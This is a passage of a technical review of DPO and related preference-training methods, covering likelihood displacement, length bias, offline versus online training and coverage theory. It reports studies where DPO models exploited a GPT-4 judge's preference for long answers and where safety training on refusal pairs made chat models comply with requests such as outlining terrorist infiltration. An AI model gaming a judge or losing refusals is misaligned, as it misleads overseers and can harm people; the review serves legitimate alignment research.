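Rafailov and colleagues conclude that decreasing likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and "are even necessary for improvement". The plot does not establish the second claim. A model must move away from the reference to improve, but the fall in likelihood measures that distance only to the extent that the forward-KL approximation holds. The square root is also not a real number when preferred responses gain probability on average, so the plot cannot show a model that improved in that way.

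The later decline does not prove that lost likelihood causes bad summaries either, because many things change together as training moves a model further from the reference, and any of them could lower quality.

More fundamentally, the average log probability of the preferred responses does not show where the lost probability went. In the example, the average would fall by almost the same amount for a model whose share of good answers dropped from 75% to 42% as for the one whose share rose to 95%. The DPO loss could expose that failure if the dataset contained pairs of good and poor answers, but not if the responses that gained probability were absent from the dataset.

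The usual training statistics do not reliably predict win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly under DPO or SLiC. Under IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss was not strongly related to win rate either.

### Effects on benchmark accuracy

If displacement damages a model's abilities, losses that prevent it should score higher on benchmarks than DPO. Cho and colleagues compared DPO with three alternatives: DPO with an added SFT term, the penalized loss from *Smaug*, and a loss of their own that limits the influence of the dispreferred response. In their run on 1% of UltraFeedback, all three raised the probability of preferred responses, while DPO lowered it.

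They trained separate models for the benchmarks. GSM8K contains multi-step grade-school math problems, and IFEval measures how well models follow instructions. The model names give the number of parameters.

| Loss | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.91 | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| *Smaug* penalty | 29.04 | 26.46 | 72.46 |
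| Cho and colleagues' loss | 29.95 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

The alternatives beat DPO in seven of the nine comparisons, which is some evidence that displacement does harm. But the differences are at most 2.5 points, and each comes from a single run. On GSM8K, the SFT term slightly reduced accuracy, although it raises the likelihood of correct solutions more directly than the other losses do. These results are too weak to show that displacement damages reasoning. They also lack a GSM8K score for the model before preference training, so they cannot show whether DPO improved or worsened the model's reasoning.

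DPO raised the smaller model's IFEval score from 23.03 after SFT to 25.25. Because many developers have used DPO and related methods to improve instruction following and benchmark scores, Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement in these settings may often be benign and need no remedy. These gains are indirect evidence, because a model can improve on average while displacement damages some of its responses.

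Huang and colleagues blame displacement for hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in an image. After DPO, their 14-billion-parameter model's score on POPE, a test for objects that the model wrongly claims to see, fell from 88.48 to 86.89. Its score on a test of reading English text in images rose from 0.456 to 0.479. Neither change is evidence about displacement relative to the starting model, because the preferred responses had become more likely overall. Their explanation might still apply to the decline in that likelihood after its peak, and testing the model on POPE at the peak would be one way to check.

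Mouiche and Bahi used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare answers to 30 UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained with Mouiche and Bahi's modified losses beat those trained with the unmodified ones in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. Half of these comparisons used LLaMA-7B. Ordinary DPO had barely lowered the probability this model gave to preferred responses on HH, and had raised it somewhat on UltraFeedback, so preventing displacement is a poor explanation for the wins over DPO on this model. The modified loss may produce better answers for another reason, or 30 prompts may be too few to tell whether its answers are better.

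### Longer answers

Sampling answers from the trained model gives more direct evidence of where the probability goes. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH and TL;DR, sampled 256 answers from each model, and found that much of the probability goes to long answers.

In both datasets, preferred responses are only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Yet the DPO models produced answers about twice as long on average, many well outside the range of lengths in the data. Lower values of $\beta$, which allow more drift from the reference model, led to longer answers.

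This is out-of-distribution exploitation in ordinary training. The pairs give weak evidence that raters like slightly longer answers and little information about answers twice as long, yet the model moved a large share of its probability to answers that long.

Park and colleagues also examined how the implicit reward relates to length. The two had little or no correlation on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. They conclude that the implicit reward acquires a strong length bias outside its training distribution, much as a separate reward model can in RLHF.

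The regression is weaker evidence than the doubling in length, because some correlation would arise even without a bias towards long answers. The implicit reward adds up over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

When the trained model generates the text, the expected value of each token's log ratio is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token distributions, which cannot be negative. Longer generated answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards in any model that has moved away from its reference. For responses from the dataset, the expected log ratio can be negative, so longer responses do not necessarily have higher implicit rewards.

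Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The 30% to 46% range includes models they trained with a length penalty. Those models produced answers much closer in length to the SFT model's, but length still explained a large part of their implicit rewards.

Length also makes win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers as a judge. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training increased only length and KL divergence. With a length penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs. Park and colleagues suspect that, without the penalty, the model quickly exploited the judge's bias and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. If they are right, some of the early rise in win rate that Rafailov and colleagues observed as likelihoods fell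 may also reflect longer summaries rather than better ones.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the length regression across model sizes. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more in models that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move from the reference, relies more on simple features such as length. They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, and its win rate still declined when it moved too far from the reference. DPO can therefore move a model beyond what its data support in ways other than length.

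## Safety training that made models less safe

For most prompts, it is hard to tell whether likelihood displacement is benign or catastrophic, because the possible responses are too varied to sort. Unsafe requests are easier to judge, since a response usually either refuses or complies. Razin and colleagues therefore looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and afterwards both complied with such requests more often.

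### Training chat models to refuse

Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used about 370 for training and 65 for testing. The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests. The setup imitates the situation of a developer trying to make a moderately safe model safer, which also arises in the later rounds of iterative DPO.

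They built a separate dataset for each model:

1. The model wrote two responses to every prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response.
4. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model called PairRM chose between them.

Each model then trained for one pass over its preference pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and a batch size of 32, or about 12 updates. The refusal rates below are for the training prompts, and the changes in log probability are averages over three runs.

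| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in log probability of preferred responses, DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Change in log probability of preferred responses, IPO | −73.4 | −65.9 |

Refusal rates dropped by similar amounts on the test prompts, which the models had not seen in training. Training with IPO, which uses a different loss function, also lowered refusal rates.

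The change in log probability is measured from the start of training to the end, so these runs meet the formal definition of likelihood displacement, unlike many of the one-token runs. The size of the fall varied considerably across runs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct under DPO, the standard deviation across the three runs was 22.1.

This experiment also gives much better evidence of where the probability went than likelihoods alone, because the judge labelled new responses written by the trained models. In one example, Gemma-2B-IT had refused twice to outline how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but after DPO it wrote the outline. In another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had refused twice to draft an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it drafted the email.

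Those examples show real compliance, but the refusal rate does not measure how dangerous the new responses were, because a vague or useless answer can count as a non-refusal just as a detailed plan does.

### Why training on refusals could reduce them

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. These pairs rank one refusal above another but don't compare refusing with complying, and every compliant answer to those prompts is an unseen response.

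The training was meant to teach the models to prefer refusing over complying, but the refusal rates imply that few pairs contained one response of each kind. If a share $R$ of the pairs contains two refusals and a share $M$ contains exactly one, the overall refusal rate is $R + M/2$. With $R$ above 70%, $M$ must be below 21% for Gemma-2B-IT and below 9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (at most about 33 of its 370 pairs). These bounds assume that the models refused as often when generating the training pairs as in the evaluation, which used a lower sampling temperature.

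The pairs behind the two examples show how DPO can weaken refusals in general. Both of Gemma-2B-IT's refusals began with "I cannot provide". DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on a shared opening, so this pair did not directly make those words more or less likely. But the model has to stop opening with those words to comply, so the change must have come indirectly, from updates to later words or other pairs that altered parameters the opening also depends on.

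In one pair for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred refusal began with "I cannot" and the dispreferred one with "I can't", much like the one-token pair "No" and "Never". If the model represents "cannot" and "can't" similarly, training can raise the probability of openings that do not refuse, as it did for "Yes" in that example. This explanation of the pair is plausible but not measured, because Razin and colleagues did not track individual words in this experiment. They found that pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than mixed pairs, as the embedding account would predict.

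Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties within same-type pairs at random instead of with PairRM. The damage can therefore occur without the simpler explanation, in which PairRM favoured softer refusals and DPO then moved the model further towards compliance.

They also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of non-refusals. Displacement occurred in both cases, and refusal rates dropped much as they had with the full dataset.

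The explanation so far predicts the result for pairs of two refusals. The result for pairs of two non-refusals is more puzzling, because refusals could in principle gain probability when the preferred non-refusal loses it. These pairs also cover few prompts. Given the initial refusal rates, they make up at most about a quarter of the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fifth for Gemma-2B-IT, and both sampled responses to those prompts were already non-refusals.

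If Razin and colleagues measured the refusal rate over the whole training set, most of the drop in that run must have come from prompts that were not in the subset. Training on some prompts would then have reduced refusals on others, so the loss of refusals would not be just a transfer of probability from the refusals in the pairs to other answers to the same prompts.

### Was the data source or the training set-up to blame?

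The responses came from the same model that DPO then trained, so the data were on-policy at the start. A mismatch between the model and the source of its data therefore cannot explain why the model began to move in the wrong direction. The data did become off-policy as the model changed, and the change was large, since a fall of 48.1 in log probability makes a response about $10^{21}$ times less likely. That drift may have made the later updates more harmful.

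Razin and colleagues also trained both models on data that were off-policy from the first step. They used SORRY-Bench, which includes human-labeled responses from a range of other models. For each prompt, they paired a refusal with a non-refusal and marked the refusal as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised the log probability of preferred responses by 54.6 for Gemma-2B-IT and 24.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and refusal rates did not fall.

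In this comparison, off-policy pairs with a clear contrast worked better than on-policy pairs that mostly lacked one. But the learning rate was also five times lower with the human-labelled data, and responses from other models may have had more room to gain probability.

The learning rate also matters for the main result. Razin and colleagues tried five values and kept the largest at which the training loss ended lower than it began. For the on-policy data this was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 50 times the rate in their experiments on UltraFeedback. Choosing the largest stable rate favours big changes, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how large it would be at a lower rate. Measuring refusal rates at several learning rates would show whether lower rates prevent the failure or only delay it.

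Fine-tuning alone is not enough to explain the drop in refusals, although Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT on apparently harmless data made aligned models less safe. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the drop with the same data and learning rate, and so did removing the pairs with high CHES scores.

The training data also contained only unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that this makes the failure more striking, since safety training usually has to balance refusals against helpfulness and this training did not. But the experiment is also less like ordinary safety training, in which developers mix many kinds of prompts and use far more than 370 preference pairs. The broader mixture might correct the drift toward unsafe responses or add to it.

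### DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF

In a larger safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, DPO did improve safety, though far less than PPO did. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons. Each entry records which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. To put safety ahead of helpfulness, they treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer response as preferred otherwise.

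The researchers started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They scored the results with two models released by the developers of SafeRLHF, one for helpfulness and one for harm, neither of which was used in training. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same developers, and a lower harm score is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
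|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT on Alpaca) | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
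| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

Plain DPO raised the safety rate by 13.8 percentage points and made the model less helpful. This was a worse result than PPO's, but at least safety improved, whereas on SORRY-Bench it declined. Part of the reason may be that this model was safe only 41.6% of the time before training, so it had more room to improve and less room to get worse than a model that already refused three quarters of unsafe requests.

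Xu and colleagues suspected that DPO did poorly because the Alpaca model had not learned from text like SafeRLHF's. They first trained the model further with SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then ran DPO again from the new model, which raised the safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8%. They attribute this gain to the smaller mismatch between the model and the data.

Some of the 16.4-point gain probably came from the better starting model. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues list a Llama-2-7B SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which appears to be the one with the extra SFT. If so, the extra SFT alone would account for 10.5 of those points. DPO's larger improvement, 19.7 points compared with 13.8 from the Alpaca model, would account for only about 6. PPO reached almost the same safety rate from either model, although the extra SFT made the resulting model more helpful.

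Xu and colleagues inferred from the outcomes that unseen responses caused DPO's weaker results, but the experiment does not show this. They did not report whether preferred responses became less likely or which responses became more likely. The safety rates could look much the same if DPO had learned too little from noisy preferences. Of the two safety experiments, only the one on SORRY-Bench measured both displacement and unsafe behaviour.

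Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. In the first round, the model with extra SFT wrote new responses, and a learned reward model labelled the preferences. Xu and colleagues then repeated the process, each time using the latest DPO model as the reference. The safety rate reached PPO's by the second round. Helpfulness stayed close to −3 in all four rounds, slightly below the starting model's, while PPO raised it to 1.69.

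A high safety rate is an incomplete measure of success because a model can reach it by refusing everything. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the on-policy responses, because iterative DPO also changed the source of the labels, the reference model and the total amount of training.

A similar comparison using the older Llama-1-7B gave broadly the same results. The safety rate was 46.5% after SFT, 93.1% after DPO, 100.0% after iterative DPO and 98.6% after PPO. Only PPO scored above Beaver on helpfulness.

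### Pairs with the same safety label

Both studies point to pairs in which the two responses have the same safety label. On SORRY-Bench, training only on such pairs lowered refusal rates. On SafeRLHF, removing pairs of two unsafe responses raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, and also removing pairs of two safe responses raised it to 95.8%.

The SafeRLHF result supports Razin and colleagues' finding less than it appears to, because likelihood displacement is not needed to explain it. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the DPO loss favours one unsafe response over the other, which is a poor way to teach safety even if training works as intended. When both are safe, the label rewards helpfulness, so removing those pairs leaves a dataset that is only about safety. As expected from this, helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86. Razin and colleagues could largely discount this kind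 of explanation because random tie-breaking gave similar results, but the SafeRLHF experiment had no equivalent control.

PPO's response to the same filtering is more informative:

| Training data | PPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate | DPO helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 99.5% | 1.69 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
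| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing same-label pairs made DPO safer and PPO less safe. The pairs therefore contain safety information that a separate reward model can use, and they harm DPO because of how it learns from them. When trained only on mixed pairs, the PPO model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that its reward model had learned to score responses only on safety, and a refusal is always safe. On these pairs, DPO was about as safe as PPO and considerably more helpful. The comparison is not exact because the PPO figures for all pairs match the run that started from the Alpaca model, while DPO started from the model with extra SFT.

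The later rounds of iterative DPO show that training on pairs with a shared label does not always cause harm. If the latest model wrote the responses in each round, as the description implies, then round 3 began with a model that was safe 99.7% of the time, and almost every new pair would have contained two safe responses. Yet the safety rate rose to 99.9% and stayed there in round 4. On SORRY-Bench, by contrast, training on a dataset made up mostly of two-refusal pairs removed much of the models' existing safety.

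One likely reason is that two safe responses can differ widely. A safe answer can offer advice, explain a risk or redirect the user, whereas refusals of the same request tend to be short and nearly interchangeable. In the embedding account, similarity between responses drives displacement, and a shared label is only a rough sign of that similarity. Another possible reason is the learning rate, which was $10^{-6}$ on SafeRLHF, a fifth of the rate on SORRY-Bench. Comparing the CHES scores of the pairs from each round with those from SORRY-Bench would help to separate these explanations.

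### How far the results extend

The models in these experiments have 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that leading developers now train. A larger model might represent two refusals more distinctly, which would reduce the interference between them. It might also refuse more consistently, so sampling two responses would produce two refusals even more often.

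Razin and colleagues cite several cases in which developers used DPO successfully, and they do not claim that it makes models less safe in general. One of these cases is the Llama 3 family. Meta used DPO in training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a 74.4% refusal rate. Another 12 updates with the same loss on badly chosen preference pairs cut that rate by more than half.

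## Offline and online training compared at equal KL divergence

KL divergence from the reference model is the usual measure of how far preference training has moved a model. Within a single offline method, quality tends to decline once KL grows large, but models trained with different methods can differ a lot in quality at the same KL. Limiting KL may therefore not prevent out-of-distribution exploitation or likelihood displacement, and matching it may not make a comparison of offline and online training fair.

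### Equal distance, different outcomes

Suppose again that a rater preferred A to B and never saw C. The table compares three trained models at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | C (unseen) | Reverse KL | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only A gains | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.37 | 0.588 |
| Only C gains | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.37 | 0.645 |
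| A and C gain | 0.342 | 0.049 | 0.609 | 0.37 | 0.588 |

All three trained models have the same KL divergence and a lower loss than the reference model. In the model where only C, the unseen response, gains probability, A loses a third of its probability and C's more than doubles, so both likelihood displacement and out-of-distribution exploitation occur. If C is harmful, this model is much worse than the one where only A gains.

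Replacing KL with another divergence would not distinguish the "only A gains" model from the "only C gains" model. The reference model gives A and C the same probability, and the two models differ only in which of these responses ends up with 0.7. Any divergence that compares a model's distribution with the reference response by response therefore has the same value for both (forward KL is 0.42). Adding the loss is not enough either. The model in which A and C both gain has the same KL and loss as the "only A gains" model but produces C three times as often.

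KL can still be informative in practice, because a training run follows one path through the possible models and KL usually grows along it. Quality may then rise and later fall as KL grows, much as it would with more training steps.

### Gao's warning about comparing methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this relationship for methods that use a separate reward model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Gao et al. used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized language models against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

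They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the reverse KL, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the whole gain has gone by four times the KL at the peak. Under the PPO formula, that happens at about 7.4 times the peak KL.

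Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of only 5.9. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. They concluded that scores follow clean trends in KL within one method, but that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

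Their two reasons were that some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only slightly. For example, if a model learns to open every answer with an odd greeting whose log probability was −20 under the reference model, its KL rises by 20, though the rest of the answer may be just as good as before.

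Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL, so it acted like stopping training sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result fits the three-response example, in which limiting the distance does not select the better direction.

### KL and win rate within one offline method

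Offline methods show a similar rise and fall. In their work on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rates of their Pythia summarization models against the square root of the reverse KL. The win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC all increased with KL at first and then decreased.

In runs that allowed a lot of drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after seeing a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. Because this decline began before the models had finished one pass through the data, repeated training on the same pairs cannot have caused it.

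The KL at which quality declined differed between models. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones at the same settings, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally kept KL lower than DPO and SLiC did, and with the largest model its quality declined little or not at all. A KL limit that worked for one model and loss could therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

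Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao's PPO formula to the offline results, using win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, which has the shape of Gao's best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as a function of the square root of KL, but they do not favor the logarithmic form over the quadratic one.

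Within one offline method, then, KL tracks the decline in quality, but this does not show that KL causes it. The same is true of the falling likelihood of preferred responses, which gave a similar hump in the same runs.

### How much KL the data can support

The useful amount of KL should also depend on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting model is at most

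$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

While $K$ is the smaller term, a larger KL budget permits a larger gain. Once $K$ exceeds the data limit, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and moving the policy further only risks overoptimization. Adding data also has diminishing returns. With $p = 1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 10%.

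To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. They optimized against the proxies by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting responses according to their proxy scores, so the experiments do not compare offline with online training.

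Within this simplified model, the theoretical limit applies to DPO as well as RLHF, because it holds however a policy uses the comparisons. It is only an upper bound on improvement, so a policy with a KL of 10 could improve by up to about 4.5 standard deviations, given enough data, or it could get worse.

### The same loss, online and offline

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training at equal KL most directly. They used the IPO loss for both, so the main difference was where the responses came from. Their four datasets were OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers.

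For each dataset, the experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. They then relabelled all the pairs with it and treated its judgements as the truth.
2. For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a proxy preference model of the same size learned from those pairs, then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote as it changed.
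4. The golden model compared each trained policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, a policy that had trained online with the golden model as its judge.

In both offline and online training, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At the same KL, the online policies generally did better. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two.

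Gao and colleagues' warning applies to the gap at equal KL. Online training might use KL more efficiently than offline training, as best-of-$n$ does compared with PPO, so the gap would not prove that offline training is inherently worse. The warning does not apply to online training's higher peaks, because that comparison uses each method's best result at any KL.

Unequal tuning is also an unlikely explanation. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three levels of regularization and two training lengths, but used a single configuration online. Earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively, though only on the summarization task.

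The online policies had no extra golden labels either. Their proxy judge was trained on the same pairs as the offline policies. The proxy may have generalized better from those pairs than the offline policies did, which would make its labels on new responses valuable. Tang and colleagues ran further experiments relevant to this possibility.

### Testing explanations for the gap

One explanation is that online training has better data coverage, because it sees a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and the proxy's labels from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets, but came close to the online result on the Chatbot Arena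 data.

The shuffled dataset contains the same responses and proxy labels as the online run, so neither coverage nor better labels alone can account for the gap on those three datasets. Shuffling removes the match between each response and the policy at the moment it is trained on that response.

That match does not have to be exact. Performance stayed about the same with a little shuffling and fell only after the order had changed considerably. Semi-online DPO relies on the same tolerance, since it generates new responses with a copy of the model that is updated only periodically during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues tested it on mathematics and instruction following. It performed about as well as fully online DPO, and both clearly outperformed offline DPO.

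Another possible explanation is that the responses in the original data were low quality. Tang and colleagues replaced both responses in every pair with samples from the final online policy, which wrote much better answers, and had the golden model relabel them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. In theory, offline IPO should produce a policy at least somewhat better than the one that wrote the data, but the trained policy was far worse than the online policy. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data could include any possible response.

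They then varied which policies generated the response pairs. Offline training worked better when at least one of the two responses came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself. This again suggests that closeness to the current policy matters more than the quality of the examples.

A policy's ability to rank responses also did not explain the quality of the responses it wrote. Offline policies correctly ranked 60% to 70% of the golden pairs, while online policies correctly ranked slightly under half but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. The proxy preference model ranked responses more accurately than any of the policies, but it became less accurate as the online policy drifted away from the preference model's training data. This may be one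 reason online training eventually overoptimized too.

### Is displacement behind the gap?

The likelihood of preferred responses fell in both offline and online training, and it fell further offline. Tang and colleagues tracked these falls over the course of training, not at equal KL divergence, so the results do not establish that offline policies lost more likelihood at the same KL divergence, or that this loss explains why offline training did worse.

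The "best-of-2" experiments give better evidence because they used a different loss, which trained the policy to reproduce the preferred response of each pair without pushing against the dispreferred one. The accounts of displacement all depend on that push, yet online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets for which Tang and colleagues discuss this loss. Offline training can therefore fall behind for reasons other than displacement.

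Coverage also explained the gap between offline and online training better with the best-of-2 loss, since offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched online training. This may be because the loss only imitates good responses, so it matters less if the model would no longer write them. Pushing down a response that has already become unlikely can do more harm, as the squeezing effect suggests.

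Tang and colleagues also repeated the IPO experiments with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the larger policies came much closer to the online result when they trained on the shuffled online data. With ordinary offline data, the gap shrank more slowly as the policies grew, and it was unclear whether it would ever close.

These experiments use a model as the judge, and the policies are small by current standards. Within those limits, they show that KL divergence alone does not explain why on-policy responses help.

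### A wider gap with different feedback

The most extreme difference between DPO and PPO comes from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems with test cases. Xu and colleagues, whose SafeRLHF experiment also favoured PPO, found that their model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO.

The SFT model could already solve some of the problems, so DPO did serious damage here. One wrong token can make a whole program fail, so if DPO moves probability from working programs to unseen ones, most of the unseen ones will not work.

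The result is hard to interpret as a comparison of offline and online training, though. DPO trained the model on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs. PPO trained the model on programs it generated itself, with rewards based on whether they passed the tests, so the model got accurate new feedback on the responses it was becoming more likely to produce. PPO's lead therefore reflects both the use of on-policy responses and a reward much more reliable than a learned reward model's. The scores alone also do not show how far either model had moved from its reference.

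### The theory of coverage

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why offline methods should be more fragile. Their analysis depends on coverage, which measures how well the reference model's responses represent those of another policy. The strongest version, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

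Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage for any performance guarantee. For RLHF, local coverage is enough, meaning that the coverage inequality holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

The proof for DPO uses three responses, A, B and C, of which the reference model covers only A and B. Suppose A and B are equally good, so the reference model's even split between them is already ideal. If the trained policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of each falls by about 10%, and the lost probability goes to C. The reverse KL is then infinite if C has zero probability under the reference model.

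This error, or even a much larger one, would not change the DPO loss, because both implicit rewards are wrong by the same amount. So the failure can occur even when the policy ranks the responses in the data correctly.

Real language models give every response nonzero probability, so the KL is large but finite. In the example, the KL is about 4.4 if C's log probability under the reference model was −50, and about 47 if it was −500.

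RLHF avoids this failure if the learned reward has a limited range. Suppose every reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal RLHF policy must score at least as well as the reference model on reward minus the KL penalty, and the reference model pays no penalty. The policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so the penalty cannot exceed that amount:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

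Developers usually clip or normalize rewards, so the assumption is reasonable for RLHF. But DPO's implicit reward depends on a log ratio, which can grow without bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give C an unlimited score.

The contrast is clear in theory, but the guarantees are of little use for predicting how real models behave. Among the roughly $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, at least one must have a reference probability of $10^{-94}$ or less, so global coverage requires a constant of at least $10^{94}$. The RLHF bound is also loose, since it allows a KL of 100 when rewards lie between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues also point out that limiting the KL does not keep the probability ratios small. For example, a policy with a KL of only 10 can give a 10% chance to a response that is about $e^{100}$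 times less likely under the reference model.

### Adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO

To test the theory, Song and colleagues built a hybrid method called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty, which it estimates from responses that the current model writes. Nobody labels these responses, so HyPO gets no new information about quality. On TL;DR summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages over three runs were:

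| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
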